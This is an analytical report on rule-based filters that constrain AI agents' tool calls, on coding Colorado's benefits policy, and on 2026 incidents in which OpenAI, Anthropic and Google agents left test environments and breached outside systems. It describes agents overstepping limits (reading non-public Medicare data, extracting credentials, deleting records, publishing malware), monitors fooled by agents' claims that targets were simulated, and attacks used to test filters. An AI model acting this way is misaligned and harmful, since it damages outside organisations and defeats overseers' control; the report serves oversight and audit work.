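With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A second experiment with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26 percent of tasks with the checks and 8 percent without them. The improvement came mainly from tasks where a check had blocked a tool call, as one would expect if the checks caused it.

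In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, whereas agents without them did so at most once in 16. The cancellation check relied on the database, so the customer's false information did not affect it.

The four checks varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's correct solution and found that all 161 blocks by the cancellation check were right, but only 2 of the 42 by the baggage check were. They also removed checks one at a time from a set of five candidates. Success fell when they removed the cancellation check and rose when they removed any of the others. A check can be perfectly predictable and still be wrong nearly every time, so an owner needs to audit each one separately.

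The experiment does not show why blocking helped. Each rejection came with a reason, which may account for some of the improvement. The team also did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much, though it probably would not have in the case of the lying customer. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the team did not repeat that test. On one task, the same check repeatedly blocked the agent, and it failed all five times.

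The effect disappears when the tools already enforce the rules. In the shop part of the benchmark, a forbidden cancellation produces an error even without an added filter. With extra checks, success on eight tasks there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The difference could be chance, and the researchers attribute it largely to a coding mistake in a check.

FORGE showed a similar pattern on the same benchmark. Averaged over three models, it raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the shop tasks. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

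LeanGuard did not raise the success rate. Across its five models and all three companies, the rate went from 72.7 percent without the filter to 70.9 percent with the filter and hints, which could be chance, and to 68.9 percent with bare refusals, which probably was not. The likely reason is that there was little damage to prevent. In 1,390 unfiltered episodes, the researchers found only 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something. Two of LeanGuard's rules were also stricter than the benchmark's own policy. A filter can improve an agent's work when the agent often makes forbidden changes and the tools don't block them. Otherwise, the agent's owner should expect it to complete fewer tasks in exchange for the added safety.

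These systems also differ in what they do when a check crashes. The airline checks let the call through, so that a bug in the filter cannot stop legitimate work. LeanGuard refuses the call, as it does when information is missing. Refusing is safer for a payment, but the owner must also watch for legitimate calls blocked by crashes.

### What LeanGuard's proof covers

LeanGuard and the coding-agent filter Tether both use Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Such checks remove some doubts about a filter but not others.

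LeanGuard's rules can refer to past events. A rule might require that the agent has looked up an order before changing it, or that a condition has held ever since some earlier event. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of such rules in formal logic, separately from the program that checks them. They then proved that the program permits a call exactly when the recorded history satisfies the rules under that definition. The proof would have failed if a programming error had made the program evaluate "since" as "once".

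The proof assumes that every consequential call goes through LeanGuard, that the software connecting it to the company's database reports the facts correctly, that the rules match what the company wants, and that a recorded confirmation reflects what the customer meant. For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, giving 45 rules in 583 lines. In the experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong confirmations, so LeanGuard applied its rules correctly but to false evidence.

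On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the agents were only allowed to read data in this test, so their success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The telecoms tasks are a fairer test because few of them require changing anything. On these tasks, the attack success rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75 percent. LeanGuard cannot block attacks that cause harm through what the agent writes to the customer, and 30 percent of these still worked in customer service and travel.

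### Tether and commands that hide their effects

A refund call includes the amount, but a command to run a script gives little idea of what the script will do. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) therefore run each command before deciding whether to allow it. The command works on a disposable layer over the computer's files, and a proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into a few basic actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the rules permit these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

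Like FORGE, Tether tracks where data came from, but it attaches the labels to files. Suppose an agent uploads a public report to an outside site, copies a sensitive list of servers over the report, and then runs the upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but it marks the report as sensitive after the copy. It therefore blocks the second upload, even though the command is the same.

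Sistla and colleagues proved general facts about the rule language, such as that adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing prohibition. They also proved seven properties of the rules they tested. One is that if the agent's working context contains no data labelled secret at the start, none will enter it, however many permitted actions the agent takes.

These proofs cover the basic actions, but they do not establish that Tether translates a real command into the right ones. A single missed copy could leave a sensitive file marked as public. The researchers tested the translation instead, by moving files around in many randomly chosen ways and by having another model try to get past the filter. The tests uncovered gaps. One early version, for example, overlooked hard links, which let a single file have two names. Over three versions, the attacking model's success rate fell from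 40 percent to zero on ten tasks. This is encouraging, but testing cannot give the certainty of a proof. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the people who decide which files to label secret.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. In 17 of those 74 runs, a command such as a search through every file had opened secret files, and Tether had to treat them as read by the agent. The researchers, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, also tested Anthropic's auto mode, a learned classifier that reviews a coding agent's calls. It caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When given Tether's rules as text, it wrongly blocked only 3.5 percent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but caught 89.2 percent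 of the attacks.

The comparison favours Tether in two ways. It includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which leaves out work with databases and programs that keep running in the background. The researchers had also revised their rules after trying them on runs from the benchmarks, so a fair test would need runs not used in writing the rules. Tether can block all use of databases and background programs, but many coding agents could not do their jobs without them.

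Some attacks do not break any rule about the movement of data. An agent allowed to edit a program can insert a harmful line, and Tether cannot distinguish this from any other edit. By the researchers' count, 28 percent of the runs on one benchmark and 22 percent on the other could be judged only by reading what the agent wrote. They suggest adding a learned classifier for these cases, which would bring back the tradeoff between false blocks and missed violations.

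## Turning written policy into code

LeanGuard's proof assumes that the rules match the company's policy. Filters are supposed to make mismatches easy to find, because people write the rules and other people can read them. The most thorough test of that claim comes from a public benefits system that predates language-model agents by well over a decade.

### Colorado's benefits system

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to work out who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. The programmers had to turn legal text into coded rules, as the author of a filter does, though the system involved no learned policy and judged applicants instead of another program's proposed actions.

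Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007. Some of them had these effects:

- The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.
- It refused Medicaid to pregnant women on the ground that they were "not in an approved facility".
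- It stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.
- It gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. An appeals board held that Colorado owed the federal government almost $11 million for food stamps it had issued improperly. A newspaper described the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007. Meanwhile, officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result, which left false information in some case files that would mislead later auditors.

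### Why human authorship did not help

Citron attributes many of the errors to programmers who knew little about benefits law and preferred yes-or-no questions. One federal rule limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. It has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to more. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

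She argues that, in law, such a programmer has made a new rule. A US agency changing a rule of this kind must normally publish its proposal and consider the public's comments. In Colorado the code changed the policy without giving the public a chance to object. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) lists the breach of these notice-and-comment requirements among the legal grounds for challenging such systems. The change need not be deliberate, and according to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers put wrong rules into benefits systems mostly through mistakes or inattention.

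Caseworkers reviewed the Colorado system's decisions before they became final but still let vast numbers of errors through. Citron cites research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a person who lost benefits could not easily tell whether the decision was based on wrong facts or a wrong reading of the law.

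Citron requested the decision tables and the programmers' notes under open-records law but received only the list of corrections. Her count of wrong rules comes largely from that list, so it covers errors the state had already found, and the true number may be higher. People had written all these rules, but outsiders could not see them, and not all the insiders who could see them knew the law.

### Citron's remedies

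Citron wants automated systems to keep an audit trail that records, for every small decision, the rule applied, the facts used and the person who entered those facts. Citron also wants vendors to publish their source code, except for systems such as terrorist watch lists. Officials who hear appeals should receive training about automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

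She also wants agencies to test the rules against made-up cases. Independent policy experts would write the cases and the correct outcome for each, and the agency would run them before launch, during the rollout and after every policy change. The collection should keep growing so that a vendor cannot simply program the expected answers. EDS had not tested the Colorado system for mistakes in the encoded policy, and the state had tried it in a few counties for only 20 days. A 2007 audit of a similar system in Texas used only six test cases and found wrong food stamp decisions in four of them.

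Testing can correct more cases at once than an appeal, which usually corrects only one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw made this argument soon after the Supreme Court's 1970 ruling on welfare hearings. He called for a quality assurance system because fair hearings alone would not make decisions accurate.

These remedies assume that there are rules to publish. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. A reviewer could still test such a system with made-up cases, but might have no table to correct.

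### Linking each rule to a sentence

*NOMOS* uses a language model, in the role of Colorado's programmers, to compile a company's written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls. Ordinary code then looks for mistakes in the rules. Each rule has five parts, shown here for an airline rule.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 |
| Type | Prohibition |
| Tools | update_reservation_flights |
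| Predicate | cabin_is_basic_economy |
| Policy sentence | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." |

The policy sentence is copied exactly, so a reviewer can compare it with the rule without searching the policy. When the filter blocks a call, it returns the identifier and the sentence to the agent.

The language model must choose predicates from a fixed vocabulary of 34, which people prepared for the airline, shop and telecoms tasks in τ²-bench. For each predicate, they listed the arguments it reads and the tools that can change its result. A program can then find many faulty rules by comparing names.

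The shop's policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. The checking program found those two tools on the predicate's list and removed them from the rule.

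The model extracts the rules five times, and only those that win a majority vote are kept. Structural defects like this one appeared in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. In a separate test with all the checks and the vote switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

A rule can also run without errors but enforce the opposite of the policy. Under the telecoms policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The structural checks missed the error. To catch such errors, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a filter. The backwards rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully,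 so the program flagged it.

### When a fact is missing

*NOMOS* has two types of rule. A *prohibition* blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a *precondition* blocks a call until its predicate is true. The choice between them determines what happens when the filter lacks information.

Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A programmer could write this as a prohibition with the predicate "the refund goes to some other payment method", or as a precondition with the predicate "the refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card".

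| What the filter knows | Prohibition | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Customer paid with card A; refund goes to card A | Allows | Allows |
| Customer paid with card A; refund goes to card B | Blocks | Blocks |
| Original payment method missing; refund goes to card B | Allows | Blocks |

In the last row, the filter has nothing to compare card B with, so neither predicate evaluates to true. The prohibition blocks a refund only when its predicate is true, so it lets this one through, whereas the precondition requires a true result and blocks it.

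The precondition is safer, but it blocks some customers who did pay with card B. The agent can often fix this by looking up the order and trying again. NOMOS prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Even so, nine of its ten airline rules and four of its five shop rules are prohibitions, so a reviewer needs to know what each predicate returns when a record is incomplete. Corners, the company behind NOMOS, prints every rule it enforced but withholds the code that evaluates the predicates.

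In tests on AgentDojo, one rule was meant to block messages and invitations to unknown recipients. The ban would have looked sensible to anyone reading it, but its predicate checked an argument called "recipient", which several of the guarded tools did not have. The predicate was therefore never true for those tools, and the rule never blocked calls to them. In a simulated Slack workspace, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all through this gap.

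A further check that compares argument names found the fault and substituted a broader predicate. After that, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. Without any filter, it completed 90.5 percent. The new rule blocks any target the user has not named, but ordinary work in Slack often involves people, channels and links that the agent finds by reading messages.

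### What the compiled rules missed

On τ²-bench, the team counted violations using a separate set of human-written rules. Without a filter, 66.3 percent of the calls that changed the airline's database broke at least one of these rules, compared with 2.6 percent with the compiled filter. The shop's rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, but its lower rate was not a sign of excessive caution, since the share of runs in which it completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent. For the shop, the filter made no clear difference to task success.

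The filter still let through 40 violations in the shop. In 21 of them, the agent broke one of two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One clause governs where a refund may go, much like the example above, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Most of the rest occurred because the rule requiring the customer's confirmation did not cover changes to their address. The compiler extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop's.

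To find gaps like these, a reviewer should start from the policy and look for the rule that enforces each sentence. A reviewer who starts from the rules and attaches a sentence to each one will miss any clause that was never turned into a rule. Knight Capital's reviewers made a similar mistake when they worked through a list of existing controls.

The hand-written rules had gaps too. The first version missed some breaches of the same two shop clauses and counted them as compliant. The team found the problem by having another language model judge a sample of 160 calls and checking the disagreements against the transcripts. After the team added two rules, the measured violation rate with the filter on rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

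The people and the compiler also made the same mistake about basic economy passengers. The airline's policy lets these passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, but both sets of rules block the upgrade. On recorded conversations, the hand-written rules blocked all 228 of the airline cases that the compiled rules blocked. The second language model flagged the false blocks, but it was unreliable too. In the earlier sample, it disagreed with the hand-written rules 77 times, and the transcripts showed it was wrong in 30 of those cases.

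Some disagreements could not be resolved from the policy text. The airline's policy requires a customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it doesn't say whether a single yes is enough when the agent announces three changes at once. NOMOS requires a separate yes for each change, which puts the airline agent's original violation rate at 66.3 percent. If one yes can cover all the changes, the rate was 36.8 percent. Settling this question is making policy in Citron's sense, so the policy's owner should decide it rather than whoever writes the predicate.

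### Repeatable answers and right answers

A rule is deterministic if the same facts always produce the same answer, and correct if that answer is the one the policy requires. Colorado's cancer rule was deterministic but incorrect.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) describe their rules as deterministic and auditable. A logic program uses the rules to decide whether an agent may use an outside tool, based on facts such as whether the tool can run commands or contact the internet. The researchers tested it on 16 tools, eight of which they had secretly made malicious, and the best version judged 14 correctly (88 percent). Running it again on the same facts would produce the same two errors. When they added evidence from the tools' source code, the rules detected more risky behaviour but also blocked more harmless tools.

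Ravindran and Deochake also tested ways to decide whether a particular use of a tool should be allowed during a task. A language model, a conventional program with risk scores, and their logic program all classified the 20 scenarios correctly. The logic program's advantage on this small test was that someone could inspect its reasoning.

Software engineers have ways of finding rules that are repeatable but wrong. *Rule coverage* measures which rules a set of tests triggers. A test set for Colorado with no cancer patients would never have triggered the cancer rule. *Mutation testing* checks the tests by introducing errors on purpose. For example, if someone puts the error from the AWS refund rule into a correct rule and every test still passes, the tests need a case with a refund of exactly $500.

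Both methods start from existing rules, so they can't reveal that a clause has no rule. To find such gaps, someone has to write scenarios from the policy without looking at the code, as Citron recommends. A scenario in which a basic economy passenger asks for a cabin upgrade would have exposed the airline error, provided its writer read the policy more carefully than the people who wrote both rule sets. It helps if the scenario writers apply the policy every day.

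### Letting a model read the policy

One alternative to compiling a policy, which can cause many errors, is to have a language model read the policy while the agent works. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checks the whole procedure, whereas the same researchers' earlier system, PolicyGuard, checked individual actions. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the policy, the conversation and a diagram of the required steps, then gives the agent the next step.

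This can catch failures that a filter on tool calls would miss. A telecoms agent has to diagnose a fault, give the customer instructions and verify the result, and it may do all of this without making a call that changes the company's records. By the researchers' count, 54 percent of the requirements in the telecoms policy concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5 percent in the airline and shop policies.

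With GPT-5.4 as both agent and reader, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 19 to 61 percent for telecoms and from 46 to 62 percent for the airline. It hardly changed for the shop.

Kang and colleagues also ran the airline tasks with ToolGuard, a system that compiles a policy into fixed code. On single attempts, ToolGuard raised success from 86.5 to 96.9 percent on tasks where the agent had to refuse something, but lowered it from 43.3 to 21.2 percent on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change. PolicyGuide reached 97.9 percent on the first kind of task and 58.7 percent on the second. The comparison covers one compiler and 50 tasks, but it supports the complaint that fixed code can enforce a policy's prohibitions while hindering actions the policy allows.

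The diagram of steps contributed a lot to this success. PolicyGuide completed 67.5 percent of a smaller set of telecoms tasks in all four attempts with the diagram, but only 35 percent when the second model had just the policy text. A language model had drawn the diagram in advance, and the researchers had checked it against the policy. Even a system that reads the policy while it runs therefore benefits from a fixed translation that people can inspect.

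PolicyGuide's protection is also weaker than a filter's. It stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message and tells the agent what it missed. If the agent ignores this and immediately tries again, the change goes through. A reader that blocked every change it judged unauthorised would close that gap, but it could still make mistakes and would be slow. *NOMOS* tested a rebuilt PolicyGuard-style reader on the airline tasks and found that conversations took 74 percent longer than with compiled rules, with no significant difference in task success.

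### Clauses that need judgement

Good policies often leave room for discretion, and code tends to remove it. Citron argues that agencies should not automate a policy that lets people raise circumstances no programmer could anticipate. The word "may" in a rule is one sign that a person should decide. She also fears that agencies will choose policies because they are easy to code. The website coordinator for Massachusetts legal services told her that technical staff had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

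The obvious response is to write the suitable clauses as code and send the others to a person. Florida's benefits system did this for applicants who had reached the time limit on cash payments. A caseworker interviewed each applicant by telephone, decided whether their circumstances amounted to "hardship" and entered the answer for the system to use. In Colorado, much of the caseworkers' role in decisions was to approve results that the computer had already produced. Florida's arrangement protects better against automation bias because the caseworker decides on hardship before the system produces a result.

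People have biases too, so Citron suggests that the system require them to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. Referring a case to a person is also slow, and a better design can satisfy some clauses that seem to require a referral. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking for confirmation. The hand-written rules omit this requirement because a program cannot reliably check whether the agent's message included the details. But a program could take the details directly from the proposed call and display them to the customer next to a confirmation button.

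The reply works for clauses that the programmer recognises as matters of judgement, but it fails when the code rules out a case before any person sees it. In 2005, Florida's online application form made people choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. The form was the only way to apply, so caseworkers could not help these relatives or overrule the system. The state agreed to add the missing option when it settled a legal challenge.

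## The 2026 agent incidents and who answered for them

A rule can match its policy exactly and still have no effect if the agent takes a path where nobody installed the rule. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their agents had entered outsiders' computer systems. The agents were doing internal research tasks or security tests, and at least OpenAI's and Anthropic's ran without the full safeguards of a released product. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how well coded filters work, but better evidence about accountability, because each company had to work out what had happened and decide whom to tell.

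OpenAI prompted the discoveries on 21 July by disclosing that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their old records, and Google heard from its testing partner. In the published accounts of these three cases, none of the organisations whose systems an agent entered was the first to notice the intrusion.

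| | OpenAI | Anthropic (three incidents disclosed in July) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent entered the systems | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | From April (a fourth incident, found in August, dates from January) | May |
| Company found out | By 12 August | 23–24 July | Late July |
| Company told those affected | 10 September | 27 July; one of three not yet reached by 30 July | Date not published |
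| Public found out | 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |
| Entry to notice | 83 days | Three to four months for the earliest of the three; at least six months for the fourth | Not known |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 3 days | Not known |
| Discovery to publication | At least 43 days | 6 days | Seven or eight weeks |

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data. Most of what outsiders know about the breach comes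 from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline.

In the announcement covered by Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had denied the agent access to some of this information. The rule was therefore right and was applied to the agent's requests, but the dated portal failed to enforce it. Services Australia was responsible for that weakness, and OpenAI was responsible for the agent.

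None of these accounts describes a check on OpenAI's side that compared the agent's requests with what its task allowed. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in unintended ways. Such an alarm may not block anything, but it can shorten the delay. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

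OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information it did access included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and it created a small test file on the server. Services Australia could partly check this account against its own logs. Its staff searched them for anything OpenAI had not reported, and by 18 September they had found no evidence of access to personal data. Few outsiders have independent records like these when they question a developer about its agent.

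OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message about a day and a half later, and the portal stayed online until 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

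The government was therefore responsible for the last two weeks of delay. It spent some of that time confirming the weakness and securing the portal, which is a good reason to wait before publishing. But on 18 September the agency's head of information security also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. If OpenAI had agreed, each of the two organisations with the most to explain could have delayed the other from informing the public.

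### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI apologised publicly in late September and promised an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

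Kwon gave two explanations for how OpenAI had handled the notice. The company had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone, and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He conceded that neither was good enough. The second is harder to accept because the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an Australian news story reposted by Head Topics.

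Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. To OpenAI's credit, it reported something it could probably have kept quiet, but this also means Australia depended on the company's willingness to search its own files. OpenAI said that search was costing more than $500,000 a day and covered about 50 petabytes of data, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

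The hearing met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. Members of parliament could question the company, and the chair told its representative that the incident was "utterly unacceptable". The company faced mainly embarrassment, which Bovens counts as a consequence, and the prospect of new laws. Head Topics reported that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

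That exchange took place on 10 November, when the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, but both measures are still only plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, and set neither a rule nor a start date.

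The government has been less open about its own role. The *Terms of Reference* of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) made Services Australia a collaborator in the review, even though it covered the government's preparedness and response. The agency knew the facts best, but it also had an interest in the findings. The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The emails and messages became public only on 23 November, after a senator requested them.

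In September Marles had said that the agent's dealings with other government websites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal". But according to the timeline built from the documents, the agent tried to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

### Anthropic's tests

In Anthropic's case, the main limit, isolation from the internet, was missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts in July.

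The isolation existed in the plan and in the prompt, but nothing on the machines enforced it. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope, so there was no limit on targets, even in writing. A rule engine could have compared each destination with a list of permitted systems, but somebody would first have had to write the list. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. It might have, but enforcement would still have depended on the model.

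Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses on released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. It says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Switching them off was safe only if the isolation worked, and the company did not adequately check that it did. Uber took a similar risk in Tempe when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking and relied on an operator to watch the road.

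Four runs of the model Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Another model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which gave it access to a security company. An unreleased research model entered a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An automatic check at the public registry where Mythos 5 had published the software removed it after about an hour. Anthropic, which did not run the registry, reports no other automatic check that acted against any of this activity.

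Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had built the environment. The market access rule places a similar responsibility on a broker that uses a vendor's software, but Anthropic took it on voluntarily and only after the breaches.

### What the transcripts could establish

Anthropic could reconstruct the incidents because it had kept transcripts of each model's actions, the results and the model's written reasoning. It had not monitored the transcripts closely enough at the time, much as Knight's staff had left 97 warning emails unread. When Anthropic later searched 141,006 test runs, it identified all three incidents within two days.

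Preparing for outside review exposed a gap in that first search. In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the affected organisations had waited at least six months for notice. In a follow-up published in September, Anthropic reports that it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

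In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to the database. The September summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets basing such strong claims on those statements.

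Anthropic tested what Mythos 5 had written by restarting the model from points in the transcript and altering the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, which had been a reason for optimism in July, also seems less reassuring now, because that model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

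An auditor should therefore treat an agent's stated reasons as claims to be tested. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated without testing it. Records of the agent's actions are more reliable, though outsiders still have to trust that the company kept them complete and unaltered.

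Anthropic's main outside examiner is METR, under an eight-week agreement that can be extended. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR can therefore ask questions and reach a judgement, but Anthropic made the agreement voluntarily and METR has no regulator's power behind it, unlike the consultant that the SEC imposed on Knight. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It has not named the organisations that its models entered, and in July it withheld the other transcripts to protect those organisations.

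### Google's unannounced test

Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. The test environment again lacked its intended isolation because it had been left online. The fictional target also shared its name with a real company, as in one of Anthropic's tests. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that Irregular had been involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A fault in a shared testing firm's procedures can affect all the developers that use it, so each has reason to check the isolation for itself.

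Irregular told Google in late July, about two to three months after the test. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but chose not to tell the public, and confirmed the incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It reasoned that no damage had occurred, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the organisation. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look for weaknesses, and these three companies had given no such permission.

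Google also told the *Journal* that it did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because Gemini had stopped each time it realised the systems were real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports this claim, which may be true. But Anthropic said much the same about its research model in July, and the reruns later suggested the model might easily have continued. Checking Google's claim would require the transcripts and similar reruns, and the press accounts mention neither.

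In a statement quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, Irregular says it contacted the affected organisations during its investigation and has fixed all known problems on its side. Neither firm has named the three companies or the version of Gemini. The coverage does not give the date of the notices or identify who at Google decided against telling the public. The *Journal* could ask about these details and embarrass the company, but it could not make anyone there answer.

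## Records, reviews and change procedures that make a filter auditable

Investigators can check a claim like Google's about Gemini only if they have a trustworthy record of what the agent did. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues work out what the record must contain. In their example, an office agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

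An auditor who looks into this has to reach a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*).

Here *s* is the action, *c* is the context in which the agent took it, *ν* is the verdict on the rule (either "comply" or "violate"), *r* is the responsible person or component, and *σ* is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on a different property of the records, which gives the five dimensions of auditability.

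| Dimension | The auditor's question | A log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Lists a database query but not its arguments or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Omits an attempt that the filter blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Has no field for an approval that the rule requires |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Names the agent that made a call but not the one that delegated the task |
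| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Allows anyone with database access to edit it |

A log can record every action but leave out so much detail that it is almost useless. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that matter to the rules, and reconstructing each one takes five pieces of information. If the log lists all ten actions but keeps only two of the five pieces for each, its coverage is 100 percent and its fidelity is 40 percent. Nian and colleagues measure the two separately because improving coverage requires more entries, while improving fidelity requires more fields in each entry.

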